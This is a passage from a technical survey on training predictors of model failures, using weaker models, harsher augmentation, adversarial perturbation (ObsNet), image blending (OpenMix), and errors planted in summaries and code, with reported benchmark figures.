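The first final model makes both of its errors on questions that the weak model also got wrong, so the predictor catches them. The second final model has learned B but makes a new mistake on J. Perhaps J is a famous riddle with one word changed. The final model has learned the original riddle and confidently gives its usual answer, while the weak model has never learned it and answers the question as written. The weak model's records then mark J as safe, and the final model's maximum class probability does not flag the error either.

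### How far weak and strong models share their errors

If the base model has an error rate *a*, and *D* is the share of examples on which it is wrong and the weak model right, then

share of the base model's errors that the weak model also makes = 1 − D/a

This is 100% for the first final model in the table and 50% for the second. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) calls *D* the dominance probability and reports that it falls on ImageNet as the accuracy gap between two models grows. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind, so *D* can fall while D/a stays the same.

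*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compares five sizes of the language model BERT on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Even two models of the same size gave different answers on about 8% of examples when fine-tuned with different random seeds, so comparing single training runs would be misleading. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained 50 versions of each size. On the sentence task, the largest size was about 10 percentage points more accurate than the smallest overall, but it did worse on at least 4% of examples.

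On 0.9% of the examples, the smallest model size was almost always right and the largest was almost always wrong. The largest size had an error rate of about 16%, so these examples account for roughly 6% of its errors. Wrong or debatable labels explain some of these errors, but a manual check found that 66% of these examples had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of other examples.

Recent models show similar reversals. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, from four families, on questions about images. Each comparison was between two sizes of model from the same family on one type of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons. This happened in only 9 of 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in each family.

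These counts show which model was ahead, but a larger model can be well ahead and still get questions wrong that a smaller one gets right. In one of the most extreme cases, a jigsaw task, the 32-billion-parameter model in the Qwen3-VL family got 57 of 150 questions wrong, and the 4-billion-parameter model got 44 of those 57 right, so the small model's errors would have been very poor predictors of the large model's. Size may not be the cause of such differences, because models in a family can also differ in their training data and other components.

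In text-only tasks, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66.1% to 41.5%. The study selected these problems because the small models did better on them, so chance may account for part of the gap.

The weaker model should also be closely related to the base model. In two text-classification tasks in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the errors of decoder models, the type behind most chatbots, overlapped about 2.2 times as much with each other as with those of RoBERTa, an older type of language model. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) finds that models which hold up unusually well on changed inputs violate the assumption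 that *D* is low. An earlier checkpoint of the base model is therefore probably a safer choice than a small, unrelated model.

Models of similar strength can share most of their errors even when they come from different companies. In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 financial passages, and 27 of these errors were the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorted 130 language models into five bands by performance and found that errors were more similar in the higher bands. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

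These comparisons don't test whether a strong model repeats a weak one's mistakes. But if weak models' mistakes are more scattered, a related model that is only moderately weaker should be a better source of errors. A high share of common errors is not enough, because a model that is wrong about everything shares all of the base model's errors but provides no information about which inputs are harder. Developers can instead check on held-out data whether the base model fails more often where the weaker model was wrong than where it was right.

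### Mistakes that come with greater ability

In Meek's terms, a half-trained network makes many learner errors and a small one makes many representation errors. More training or more parameters can remove both kinds. A predictor that learns from these models therefore gets many examples of mistakes caused by insufficient learning, including many that the base model no longer makes, but none that only a more capable model makes.

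Weaker and stronger models make some of the same kinds of mistake. In *Blind Spots* (2026), small and frontier language models worked on command-line tasks. Repeating steps, disobeying the task specification and checking the work poorly were among the most common failures for every model, and all three were considerably more common in the small models than in GLM-5.2, a stronger model. But these categories are broad, and two models that both check their work poorly can still fail on different tasks and leave different signs of failure in the text.

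A predictor that reads the base model's answers depends on the signs of error in them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to check each other's solutions. On a shared set of math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often made surface errors such as contradicting themselves, while strong models were more likely to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

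Zhou and colleagues prompted their checkers rather than training them on weak models' errors, so this evidence is indirect. But a predictor trained on such errors could easily learn to look for contradictions, a shortcut that would fail on a more coherent model. When small verifiers did surprisingly well on a large model's solutions, Cobbe and colleagues similarly suggested that the verifiers may often rely on coarse cues to separate one particular model's right and wrong solutions.

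Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained language models to judge another model's answers, then used the judgments to train that model. The model improved more when the judge had learned from that model's own answers than from other models' answers.

A predictor trained on the right model's errors can still become outdated if that model keeps training, because those errors will have come from an earlier, weaker checkpoint. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic answer checking, describes a model for scoring reasoning steps that learned from a fixed set of solutions and became less accurate as the model it scored continued to train.

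## Altering inputs until the model fails: augmentation, corruption and adversarial attack

Developers can collect errors from the finished base model, rather than from a weaker model or early checkpoint that nobody will deploy, by making its inputs harder. They alter labelled inputs without changing the right answer, for example by blurring a picture slightly, and then train the predictor to tell whether the model answers each one correctly. The predictor usually trains on unaltered inputs as well, and its final test should use fresh, unaltered ones.

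The base model will get some altered versions of an image wrong even if it has memorized the original, so altering the training set can produce as many errors as the predictor needs. These synthetic errors are worth learning from only if the original label is still correct. A simple test is whether a person who has only the altered input would still give the original answer. Stronger alterations cause more errors but are less likely to pass this test.

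### Harsher augmentation: masked speech

Most networks already train on randomly altered inputs (augmentation), which makes them more robust. These alterations therefore cause few errors, so training a failure predictor requires harsher ones.

Researchers have tried this mainly in speech recognition, where the usual augmentation is *SpecAugment* (Park, Chan and colleagues, 2019). It slightly warps the spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each pitch and moment, and blanks out random bands of pitch and random stretches of time.

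Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, trained a recognizer on 100 hours of audiobooks with two time masks per recording, each up to 40 frames long. They trained the failure predictor on the same recordings, but with ten masks of up to 50 frames each. At the usual 10 milliseconds per frame, and if mask lengths are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, the masks hide about 0.4 seconds of a recording for the recognizer and almost 2.5 seconds for the predictor, out of an average of 12.7 seconds.

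The recognizer outputs word pieces (fragments of words). For each masked recording, Li and colleagues aligned the recognizer's eight best transcriptions with the true transcript. They labeled wrong or extra word pieces as errors. They did not label missing words, because the transcription contains nothing to attach a score to. The predictor is one small layer that takes the recognizer's internal state as input and adds 0.4% to the recognizer's size.

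On new audiobook recordings, the predictor's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.990, compared with 0.976 for the recognizer's own probabilities. On a harder set, the figures were 0.958 and 0.912. These figures treat correct word pieces as the positives, so their baseline is high and they aren't comparable with AUPR-Error. Li and colleagues did not train a predictor on normally masked audio for comparison, so the gain may come more from the internal features than from the harsher masks.

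The label remains true only if enough of each word survives the mask, or enough context remains to work out what is missing. A half-second mask can hide a whole word. If the recognizer then guesses wrong, its output does differ from what the speaker said, but the predictor learns to predict errors on words that fall in silent gaps, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

False errors can come from how words are split into pieces, as well as from masks. In *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021) note that a recognizer can spell "morning" as "mor" and "ning" while the transcript has "morn" and "ing", so comparing word pieces gives two errors in a correct word. They labelled whole words instead and gave the predictor more context from the recording. On voice searches, it reached an AUPR-Error of 0.466 and an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.347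 and 0.885 for a similar network trained on word pieces. The predictors and the recognizer were all trained with added noise and telephone-quality sound, so the predictors' training audio was no harsher than the recognizer's.

*Residual Energy-Based Models for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) suggests masking the training audio harshly enough that the word error rate on it ideally matches the rate on ordinary held-out recordings. The paper's predictor gives one score to a whole transcription, and it also trains on the true transcripts as guaranteed correct cases. With a strong recognizer that had a word error rate of 2.6%, the predictor raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.786 to 0.928, with correct cases as positives.

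Matching the error rates helps keep the predicted probabilities realistic, but it doesn't match the kinds of error. Masks remove sound, while many natural errors come from unfamiliar names, accents or ways of speaking. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how far the masked errors carry over. The recognizer and the predictor were trained on audiobooks, and the tests included public talks and telephone calls. The table gives the equal error rate for single words, which is the miss rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms have equal rates. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

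| Test speech | Word error rate | Recognizer's own probabilities | Predictor trained on masked audiobooks | Same, plus audio and text from the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 2.7% | 21.6% | 16.4% | – |
| Audiobooks, harder | 4.9% | 19.9% | 15.4% | – |
| Talks | 9.4% | 24.1% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Telephone calls | 28.3% | 20.2% | 18.6% | 14.8% |

The predictor reduced the equal error rate by about a quarter on both audiobooks and talks, but by only 8% on telephone calls, which differ more from audiobooks. Even on talks, its probabilities were less informative than the recognizer's own. Normalized cross-entropy, which measures how much the scores reduce uncertainty about which words are right, was 0.122 for the predictor and 0.168 for the recognizer.

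The last column shows a way to handle new kinds of speech that have no transcripts. Li and colleagues ran the recognizer on the unmasked recordings and treated its output as correct. They then masked the same recordings, ran the recognizer again, and counted every difference from the first output as an error. The predictor also received information from a language model trained on text from the new domain.

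The method's labels are only as accurate as the unmasked transcripts it treats as true. At a word error rate of 28%, many of the transcripts of telephone calls must contain mistakes. If the recognizer makes the same confident mistake with and without the mask, the predictor learns to treat the word as correct. The method still helped a good deal on telephone calls, probably because words that are sensitive to masking are often hard to recognize.

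**Alternatives to masking.** Ravi, Raj T and Arora (2024), in *TeLeS*, doubt that masking produces the full range of errors, from small misspellings to entirely wrong words. They left the audio unmasked and used a loss that gives less weight to the many easy cases. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, instead trained their recognizer on 360 hours of audiobooks and their predictor on a separate 100 hours.

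In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) did not need masks because their base model, OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper, already had a word error rate of about 10% on the volunteers' recordings they used. They compared a predictor in the style of Qiu and colleagues with a fine-tuned copy of Whisper. On eight other datasets, the Qiu-style predictor had a lower AUROC than Whisper's own probabilities on five, while the fine-tuned copy of the large Whisper model had a higher AUROC than those probabilities on all eight. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the weaker predictor had learned patterns specific to its training recordings.

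### Mixing in images of other things

Blending two pictures is a stronger alteration than hiding part of one. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenMix*, blend training images with outliers, which are pictures of things that belong to none of the base model's classes. Their method has no separate failure predictor. It changes the training of the base model so that its maximum class probability becomes a better failure score:

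1. Collect outlier images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues used 300,000 random pictures, without any that showed one of the known classes.
2. Add an extra "reject" class to the base model.
3. Blend each training image *x* with an outlier *o*, using a random share λ between 0 and 1: λx + (1 − λ)o.
4. Label the blend as λ of the true class and 1 − λ of the reject class.
5. Train on ordinary images and blends together.
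6. In use, ignore the reject class and take the highest probability among the original classes.

A blend of 70% cat and 30% bookshelf therefore has the target 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "reject". The outlier must not contain any known class, or the reject label is false. The visible evidence for the cat should also fade in line with λ, which is only approximately true because a person might still see the cat easily at 70%. The target encourages caution on blended images but does not record actual failures, because the method never checks whether the base model gets the blend wrong.

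OpenMix can be used even when the model makes no errors on its training set. Zhu and colleagues note that ConfidNet can't be used on their more accurate networks because there are no training errors to learn from. They compared the two methods on VGG-16, which still made some. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 91.2% for maximum class probability, 92.1% for ConfidNet and 93.6% for OpenMix. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 85.9%, 87.2% and 87.5%, in the same order.

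Across three other networks, OpenMix raised AUROC by 0.4 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.6 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100. The base models also became slightly more accurate. For the most accurate network on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of correct answers also accepted 22% of the errors, down from 30%.

The details of the blending mattered. The table shows Zhu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet110 network when they used only part of the method.

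| Training | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| Unblended outliers, labelled "reject" | 91.2% | 94.0% |
| Blends, with the outlier's share of the label spread over the known classes | 87.1% | 93.8% |
| Blends, with the outlier's share labelled "reject" | 92.1% | 95.0% |

Spreading the label over the known classes trains the network to be less confident in general, even when it is right, which makes errors harder to pick out. Outlier exposure, an older method, does much the same with unblended outliers, and it lowered AUROC in all six of Zhu and colleagues' comparisons. It is very good at recognizing unfamiliar objects, its original purpose, so success at that task is weak evidence that a method can predict ordinary mistakes.

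Even random noise worked as an outlier, though real pictures worked better. The gain was largest when the blends were at a moderate distance from the training images. Zhu and colleagues also tested on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 15 kinds of damage such as blur and noise, and average AUROC rose from 73.3% to 80.4%. That is a little more than a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, compared with a fifth on clean images.

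### Noise and blur

Noise and blur imitate things that happen to real inputs, so the errors they cause are partly realistic. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, mixed recordings with noise that had the pitch and rhythm of speech but no words. They used 29 signal-to-noise ratios, from 10 decibels (speech ten times as powerful as the noise) to −18 decibels (noise about 63 times as powerful as the speech).

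The paper focused on confident errors, meaning wrong word pieces to which Whisper gave a probability of at least 0.7. These made up 5.0% of all word pieces at levels above 5 decibels and 11.1% between −5 and −18 decibels. Harsh noise therefore produces more errors overall, including more that the base model's own probabilities fail to reveal.

Huo and colleagues trained a classifier to find these confident errors in the noisier recordings, giving each one a weight of 7. It found about 70% of them, but only about 30% of its alarms were correct. A second component then lowered Whisper's confidence wherever the classifier raised an alarm. On noisy test recordings, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 8.6 to 3.6 percentage points. The equal error rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.8%, so confidence matched accuracy more closely but was not much better at separating errors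 from correct outputs. Huo and colleagues also excluded outputs that looked like hallucinations, which are transcriptions with little basis in the audio, so the results don't cover one of the more serious types of recognition failure.

A speech transcript stays correct at any noise level. But at −18 decibels a listener may not be able to make out the words, and a failure there gives the predictor little information about which words the recognizer tends to get wrong. Altering a picture can make the label itself doubtful. A cat is still recognizable after a slight blur, but CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and a strong blur can remove everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog. A practical check is to show people a sample of altered inputs at each strength and drop the strengths at which their answers start to differ from the labels.

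### Attacks computed to cause an error

Noise causes errors inefficiently because most of its effects cancel out. An adversarial attack instead calculates which small change to an input would harm the base model most. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the loss, then moves each value that way by the same small amount ε.

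Suppose an image has 10,000 values and the loss has a slope of 0.01, positive or negative, with respect to each. Moving every value by ε = 0.02 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. Moving each value by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the loss by only √10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02, a hundred times less. An attack can therefore cause an error with a change that a person would hardly notice, which makes it easier to keep the original label correct.

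*Triggering Failures* (Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues, 2021) used such attacks to train **ObsNet**, a failure predictor for street scenes. The base model is a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. The main aim was to detect objects that belong to none of the network's classes, such as an animal on the road. Any class the network assigns to such an object is wrong, so detecting these objects is a form of failure prediction.

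The predictor, ObsNet, is a second network with the same architecture as the base model, and it starts from the base model's weights. It receives the image and the base model's internal features from several layers, and estimates for every pixel the probability that the base model is wrong. Training goes as follows:

1. Freeze the base model.
2. Choose a region of random shape at a random place in a training image.
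3. Attack only the pixels in that region.
4. Run the base model on the attacked image, and mark every pixel where its answer differs from the true class.
5. Train ObsNet to predict these marks.

In symbols, the attacked image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇L) · Ω

∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and Ω is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside. ε was 0.02 on one dataset and 0.001 on the other two. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture. The road still looks like road, so the original labels are still correct.

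Besnier and colleagues attack only part of each image because an unknown object takes up only part of a scene. ObsNet therefore trains on images in which the base model fails in one place and works normally around it. They also argue that attacks push the input just past the boundaries of the known classes, into areas far from the training data, where unknown objects are also likely to lie.

The tests used three datasets. CamVid OOD has real street scenes with an animal pasted into each test image. StreetHazards has computer-generated streets with 250 kinds of strange objects. BDD Anomaly has real scenes with motorcycles and trains, neither of which appears in its training images. The table gives AUROC over all pixels. Monte Carlo dropout, the strongest competing method on all three, runs the base model 50 times with random parts switched off and averages its predictions.

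| Method | CamVid OOD | StreetHazards | BDD Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 83.2% | 80.8% | 80.1% |
| ConfidNet | 85.1% | 90.3% | 81.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.1% | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| ObsNet without attacks | 89.1% | 89.7% | 81.7% |
| ObsNet with local attacks | 90.9% | 92.7% | 82.8% |

The attacks added 1.1 to 3.0 points, enough to put ObsNet ahead of Monte Carlo dropout, and ObsNet is also about 21 times faster. But most of the improvement over maximum class probability came from the network itself. On CamVid OOD, removing the connections to the base model's internal features lowered the AUROC of ObsNet without attacks from 89.1% to 74.4%.

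Besnier and colleagues also compared attacks on different regions of the image, using CamVid OOD. One version of the attack lowers the probability of the class the base model chose, and the other raises the probability of another class picked at random. Each cell gives the results in that order. The right-hand column shows the share of one group (errors or correct pixels) that ObsNet misjudges when it misjudges 5% of the other. The paper is inconsistent about which group the 5% applies to, but lower is better either way.

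| Attacked pixels | AUROC | Misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 54.2% |
| The whole image | 89.5% / 89.6% | 53.2% / 51.9% |
| Scattered single pixels | 89.2% / 89.6% | 61.1% / 54.2% |
| All pixels of one class | 90.3% / 89.9% | 45.6% / 46.8% |
| A square | 90.1% / 90.5% | 47.4% / 45.5% |
| A random shape | 90.9% / 90.6% | 44.6% / 44.6% |

Attacking a class, a square or a random shape helped, while attacking the whole image or scattered pixels hardly did. The differences between the three that helped are small enough to be partly chance. Concentrating the attack seems to matter much more than the exact shape of the attacked area.

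Attacks can in principle supply enough errors to balance the training data, but Besnier and colleagues still gave errors two to three times the normal weight because errors remained scarce. Each attack covers only part of an image, and the base model presumably withstands some of them.

When Besnier and colleagues instead used the same attacked images to train the base model, the share of pixels it classified correctly fell from 81.8% to 73.9% on CamVid OOD, and by one to three points on the other datasets. Freezing the base model avoids this loss of accuracy.

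ObsNet also did best on the ordinary CamVid test images, where there are no strange objects and all the errors are natural. Its AUROC was 90.3%, compared with 88.6% for ConfidNet and 84.4% for maximum class probability. There is no figure on these images for ObsNet trained without attacks, so we can't tell whether the attacks helped it find natural errors or whether its advantage came entirely from its larger network.

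The supplement to *Triggering Failures* adds a test with a more modern segmentation network on BDD Anomaly. ConfidNet's AUROC fell to 80.9%, below the 81.4% for maximum class probability, while ObsNet with attacks reached 83.0%. Besnier and colleagues attribute ConfidNet's result to having fewer errors to learn from. This fits the expectation that synthetic errors help most when the base model is accurate.

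### How a detector of corruption can pass for a failure predictor

When most of the errors occur on altered inputs, a predictor can score well just by recognizing the alteration. For example, the training pool might have 10,000 clean inputs, on which the base model makes 100 errors, and 10,000 corrupted inputs, on which it makes 4,000.

| | Errors | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 9,900 |
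| Corrupted | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 4,100 | 15,900 |

Now take a detector that gives every corrupted input a score of 1 and every clean input a score of 0. It knows nothing about which inputs the base model finds difficult. Corrupted inputs make up 97.6% of the errors and 37.7% of the correct cases. For a score with only two values, with ties counted as half,

AUROC = (1 + share of errors scored 1 − share of correct cases scored 1) / 2

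which gives (1 + 0.976 − 0.377) / 2, or about 0.80. Within the clean half all the scores are equal, so AUROC is 0.5, and the same is true within the corrupted half. If the inputs in use are all clean, the detector is worthless.

This shortcut reduces the training loss by 28%. A predictor that assigns every input the overall error rate of 20.5% has an average cross-entropy of 0.507, while one that assigns 1% to clean inputs and 40% to corrupted inputs has 0.365. Corruption is also probably much easier to learn to recognize than the subtle signs of a natural error.

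A higher AUROC on the whole pool doesn't guarantee a better ranking of clean inputs either. A predictor could separate errors from correct cases perfectly among corrupted inputs, score every clean input below every corrupted one, and rank the clean inputs at random. Its AUROC would be 0.98 on the whole pool, because clean errors are only 2.4% of all errors, but 0.5 on clean inputs. The final test should therefore use clean inputs, with a separate AUROC for each strength of corruption if corrupted inputs matter too.

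If a camera gets dirty in use, blur is a legitimate warning sign. Detecting corruption becomes a shortcut when corruption is much more common or much more harmful in the training pool than in use.

**The training pool should include the corrupted inputs that the base model gets right.** With these inputs, the predictor at least has to learn which corrupted inputs cause errors. In the example, removing the 6,000 correct corrupted cases would raise the corruption detector's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.99, so the predictor could score almost perfectly on the pool by detecting corruption alone.

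**Use mild alterations.** The table keeps the clean half as it was and changes only the strength of the corruption.

| Error rate on corrupted inputs | Errors gained | AUROC of the corruption detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 0.95 |

Milder corruption weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because the shortcut depends on the difference between the error rates on corrupted and clean inputs. A very accurate base model that errs on 1% of clean inputs and 5% of mildly corrupted ones still fails five times as often on the corrupted ones. Mild corruption is also more likely to leave the labels correct.

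**Error rates can be matched across corruption strengths.** If errors are equally common at every strength, a corruption detector scores exactly 0.5, so learning to detect corruption doesn't help the predictor. One way to match the rates is to discard corrupted errors until they make up 1% of the corrupted data, as in the clean data, but that keeps only 61 of the 4,000. Another is to give each clean error a weight of 66, which raises the weighted share of errors in the clean data to 40%. The predictor may then memorize the 100 clean errors, for the same reasons that heavy weights fail elsewhere.

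A compromise is to train the predictor on pairs that match an error with a correct case at the same corruption strength. The example has 24 million such pairs among corrupted inputs and almost a million among clean ones, and recognizing corruption doesn't help the predictor with any of them. Developers can choose how much weight to give the clean pairs. The resulting scores only rank inputs within the same strength, so converting them to probabilities requires some new data on whether the model was right.

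Li and colleagues masked every training recording, which avoids dividing the data into clean and corrupted halves. The predictor can still learn to count masks, since a recording with more missing sound will usually have more errors. Its scores also need adjusting afterwards, because recordings in actual use have no masks. In the 2020 study, Li and colleagues made this adjustment with ordinary held-out recordings.

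### Errors that alterations do not reveal

Even a predictor that avoids the corruption shortcut has learned where the base model fails under a particular kind of alteration, which is not quite the same as where the model is wrong on unaltered inputs.

The base model's margin on an input is its score for the chosen class minus its score for the runner-up. An attack that can reduce the margin by 2 will change an answer with a margin of 1.5 but not one with a margin of 6. Nearly all the new errors therefore come from inputs where the margin was already small or the scores are unusually sensitive. Maximum class probability will often flag the small-margin inputs without training a failure predictor.

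A confident error on a clean input may have a margin of 6 as well. For example, the base model might mistake a husky for a wolf because of the snow behind it. Slight blur, noise or a weak attack wouldn't change that answer, just as it wouldn't change a confident correct one. A predictor that has learned to equate stability with correctness would give the husky a low failure score. A stronger attack could change the answer, but it would also change thousands of correct ones, so it wouldn't distinguish the husky from them.

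The type of alteration also affects which errors appear. *Error Rate is Not Enough* (2026) examines speech recognizers for languages with little training data. Masking the training audio reliably lowered their total error rate, but it increased errors in tone and in palatalization, a change in how a speaker pronounces a consonant. Errors increased most for distinctions that were rare in the training data and hard to hear. The study used masking to train recognizers, but masks used to generate errors for a failure predictor could be just as selective. The predictor would then be trained on many mistakes that depend on short or faint sounds, and few of other kinds, such as confusing two names that sound alike.

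Altered inputs are probably still useful for training despite this bias. OpenMix improved the ranking of errors on clean CIFAR images, and training with adversarial attacks helped ObsNet detect pasted animals that had not been attacked. But both improvements were modest, and average AUROC could rise while the most confident errors remain as hard to find as before. Mixing several kinds of alteration should make the predictor less dependent on any one of them, and keeping natural errors in the training data gives it at least some examples of stable mistakes. Measuring the bias directly requires comparing predictors trained on clean, corrupted and attacked inputs, all tested on the same natural errors.

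## Planting errors in text and code

When the base model writes text or code, developers can get wrong outputs without waiting for it to fail. They take a correct output, put a mistake into it and label the result wrong:

1. Collect correct outputs, such as accurate summaries or programs that pass their tests.
2. Change each one so that it becomes wrong. A fixed rule, a language model or a person can make the change.
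3. Record what changed and where.
4. Train the failure predictor on the originals as correct cases and on the changed versions as positives.

The predictor has to read the output, because the mistake exists only there. Papers usually call such a predictor a checker, detector or critic.

When developers blur a picture or mask a recording, the base model still produces the answer, so every positive example is a mistake the model really made, though on an unusual input. A planted error comes from a rule or an edit rather than from the base model. The developers know exactly what is wrong with the output, but the base model might never make that mistake.

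A middle course is to create conditions that lead the model to make its own errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare ways of building test sets for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the available evidence doesn't support. For one of these test sets, PsiloQA, a model has to answer questions without the text it needs, so it makes something up. Far too many of the resulting errors, however, are caused by missing information.

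### Summaries with swapped names and numbers

In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built FactCC, a checker for summaries of news articles. The errors they found in the output of existing summarizers were mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns, so they wrote rules to plant errors of these kinds. The table applies the rules to an invented sentence.

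| Change | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ana Ruiz said she will open two clinics in Leeds. | right |
| Paraphrase | Ana Ruiz announced that she will open two clinics in Leeds. | right |
| Name swap | Ana Ruiz said she will open two clinics in Cardiff. | wrong |
| Number swap | Ana Ruiz said she will open seven clinics in Leeds. | wrong |
| Pronoun swap | Ana Ruiz said he will open two clinics in Leeds. | wrong |
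| Negation | Ana Ruiz said she will not open two clinics in Leeds. | wrong |

Kryściński and colleagues took each starting sentence from an article, and took the replacement names and numbers from the same article. They made paraphrases by using software to translate sentences into another language and back. They also repeated or deleted random words in both right and wrong examples, so that the checker would tolerate clumsy text. This gave them 1,003,355 examples, half of them wrong, which they used to fine-tune BERT to check a sentence against its article.

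FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 hand-labelled sentences from ten real summarization models. BERT models trained on two large general datasets, one about whether one sentence follows from another and one about fact-checking, scored 52%. Most of the errors FactCC missed were violations of common sense, which are easy for people to spot but hard to produce by rule. FactCC reads one summary sentence at a time, so it also can't catch errors that depend on several.

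Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared planted errors with the ones summarizers actually make, using two collections of news articles. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail, which FactCC also used, stay close to the article's wording. XSum summaries are a single sentence and reword the article much more freely.

Summarizers made very different mistakes on the two collections. On XSum, 60% of the errors by BART, then a leading summarizer, were additions that were not in the article, and the other 40% were distortions of something that was. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of summaries contained an error. Summarizers rarely invented anything there, and their errors were mostly misstated events, introduced when they shortened or merged sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were actually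 in hospital after a trip there.

FactCC's rules don't imitate either pattern well. They take replacements from the article, so they can't produce invented information. Nearly all the event errors they produce come from swapped pronouns.

Goyal and Durrett also planted errors in another way. They had a model paraphrase each reference summary, took its tenth-best paraphrase, and labelled any new information in it as wrong. The table gives the balanced accuracy on real summaries of the best checker they trained on each kind of data. Guessing gives 50%.

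| Training data | Tested on CNN/Daily Mail | Tested on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Errors planted by FactCC's rules | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | 55.9% | 78.7% |

The checkers scored over 90% in both collections on planted errors held out from training, so these scores did not predict that the checkers would be nearly useless on real XSum summaries.

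In the last row, natural errors beat planted ones by a wide margin on XSum but did much worse on CNN/Daily Mail. Natural errors from the wrong kind of summary can be less useful than planted errors that happen to suit the task.

Besides mismatched errors, wrong labels may help explain the XSum result. Planting gives exact labels only if the original text is correct. Both planting methods treat the reference summaries as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported information. If so, many of the training examples labeled "correct" contained the kind of invention that the checker was supposed to catch.

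### Bugs inserted into programs

Researchers have planted errors in code for years. Most of this work aims to find human programmers' mistakes, so there is no base model in the usual sense, but the training problem is the same. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) distinguished two reasons why such detectors perform poorly.

Their first detector looked for places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. They trained it on equal numbers of correct programs and programs with a planted bug, and it was almost perfect on a test set built the same way. They then replaced the test set's planted bugs with real ones from GitHub. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, fell by 7%, and recall, the share of bugs found, fell by 56%. The proportion of buggy programs had not changed, so the switch from planted to real bugs must explain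 the drop.

Finally, they added a large amount of correct code, as in a real project, and precision fell to 3%. This second drop would happen even with perfectly realistic bugs. Suppose a detector finds 90% of bugs and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct programs. If half the programs have bugs, 99% of its alarms are right, but only 4% are right if one program in 2,000 has a bug, which is roughly the rate He and colleagues cite.

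To fix this, they trained in two phases. The first used about 150,000 planted bugs and as many correct programs. The second used a few hundred real bugs among at least tens of thousands of correct programs. They compared this with several alternatives. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on real code.

| Training | Wrong variable | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3% / 35% | 10% / 49% |
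| Real bugs only | 0% / 0% | 48% / 26% |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | 6% / 24% | 13% / 42% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a realistic rate | 36% / 6% | 27% / 6% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 65% / 14% | 52% / 44% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second phase used real bugs. Adding them roughly doubled both figures for wrong variables, even though there were only 626 real bugs in training. Without the planted bugs, the detector learned to label every program correct. Mixing all the training data together also worked badly, because the planted bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to 1.

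The detector trained only on planted bugs found 119 of the 336 real wrong-variable bugs in the test set, but raised about 3,350 false alarms. A programmer would quickly switch it off, but might well use the two-phase detector, which found 46 of the bugs with 25 false alarms.

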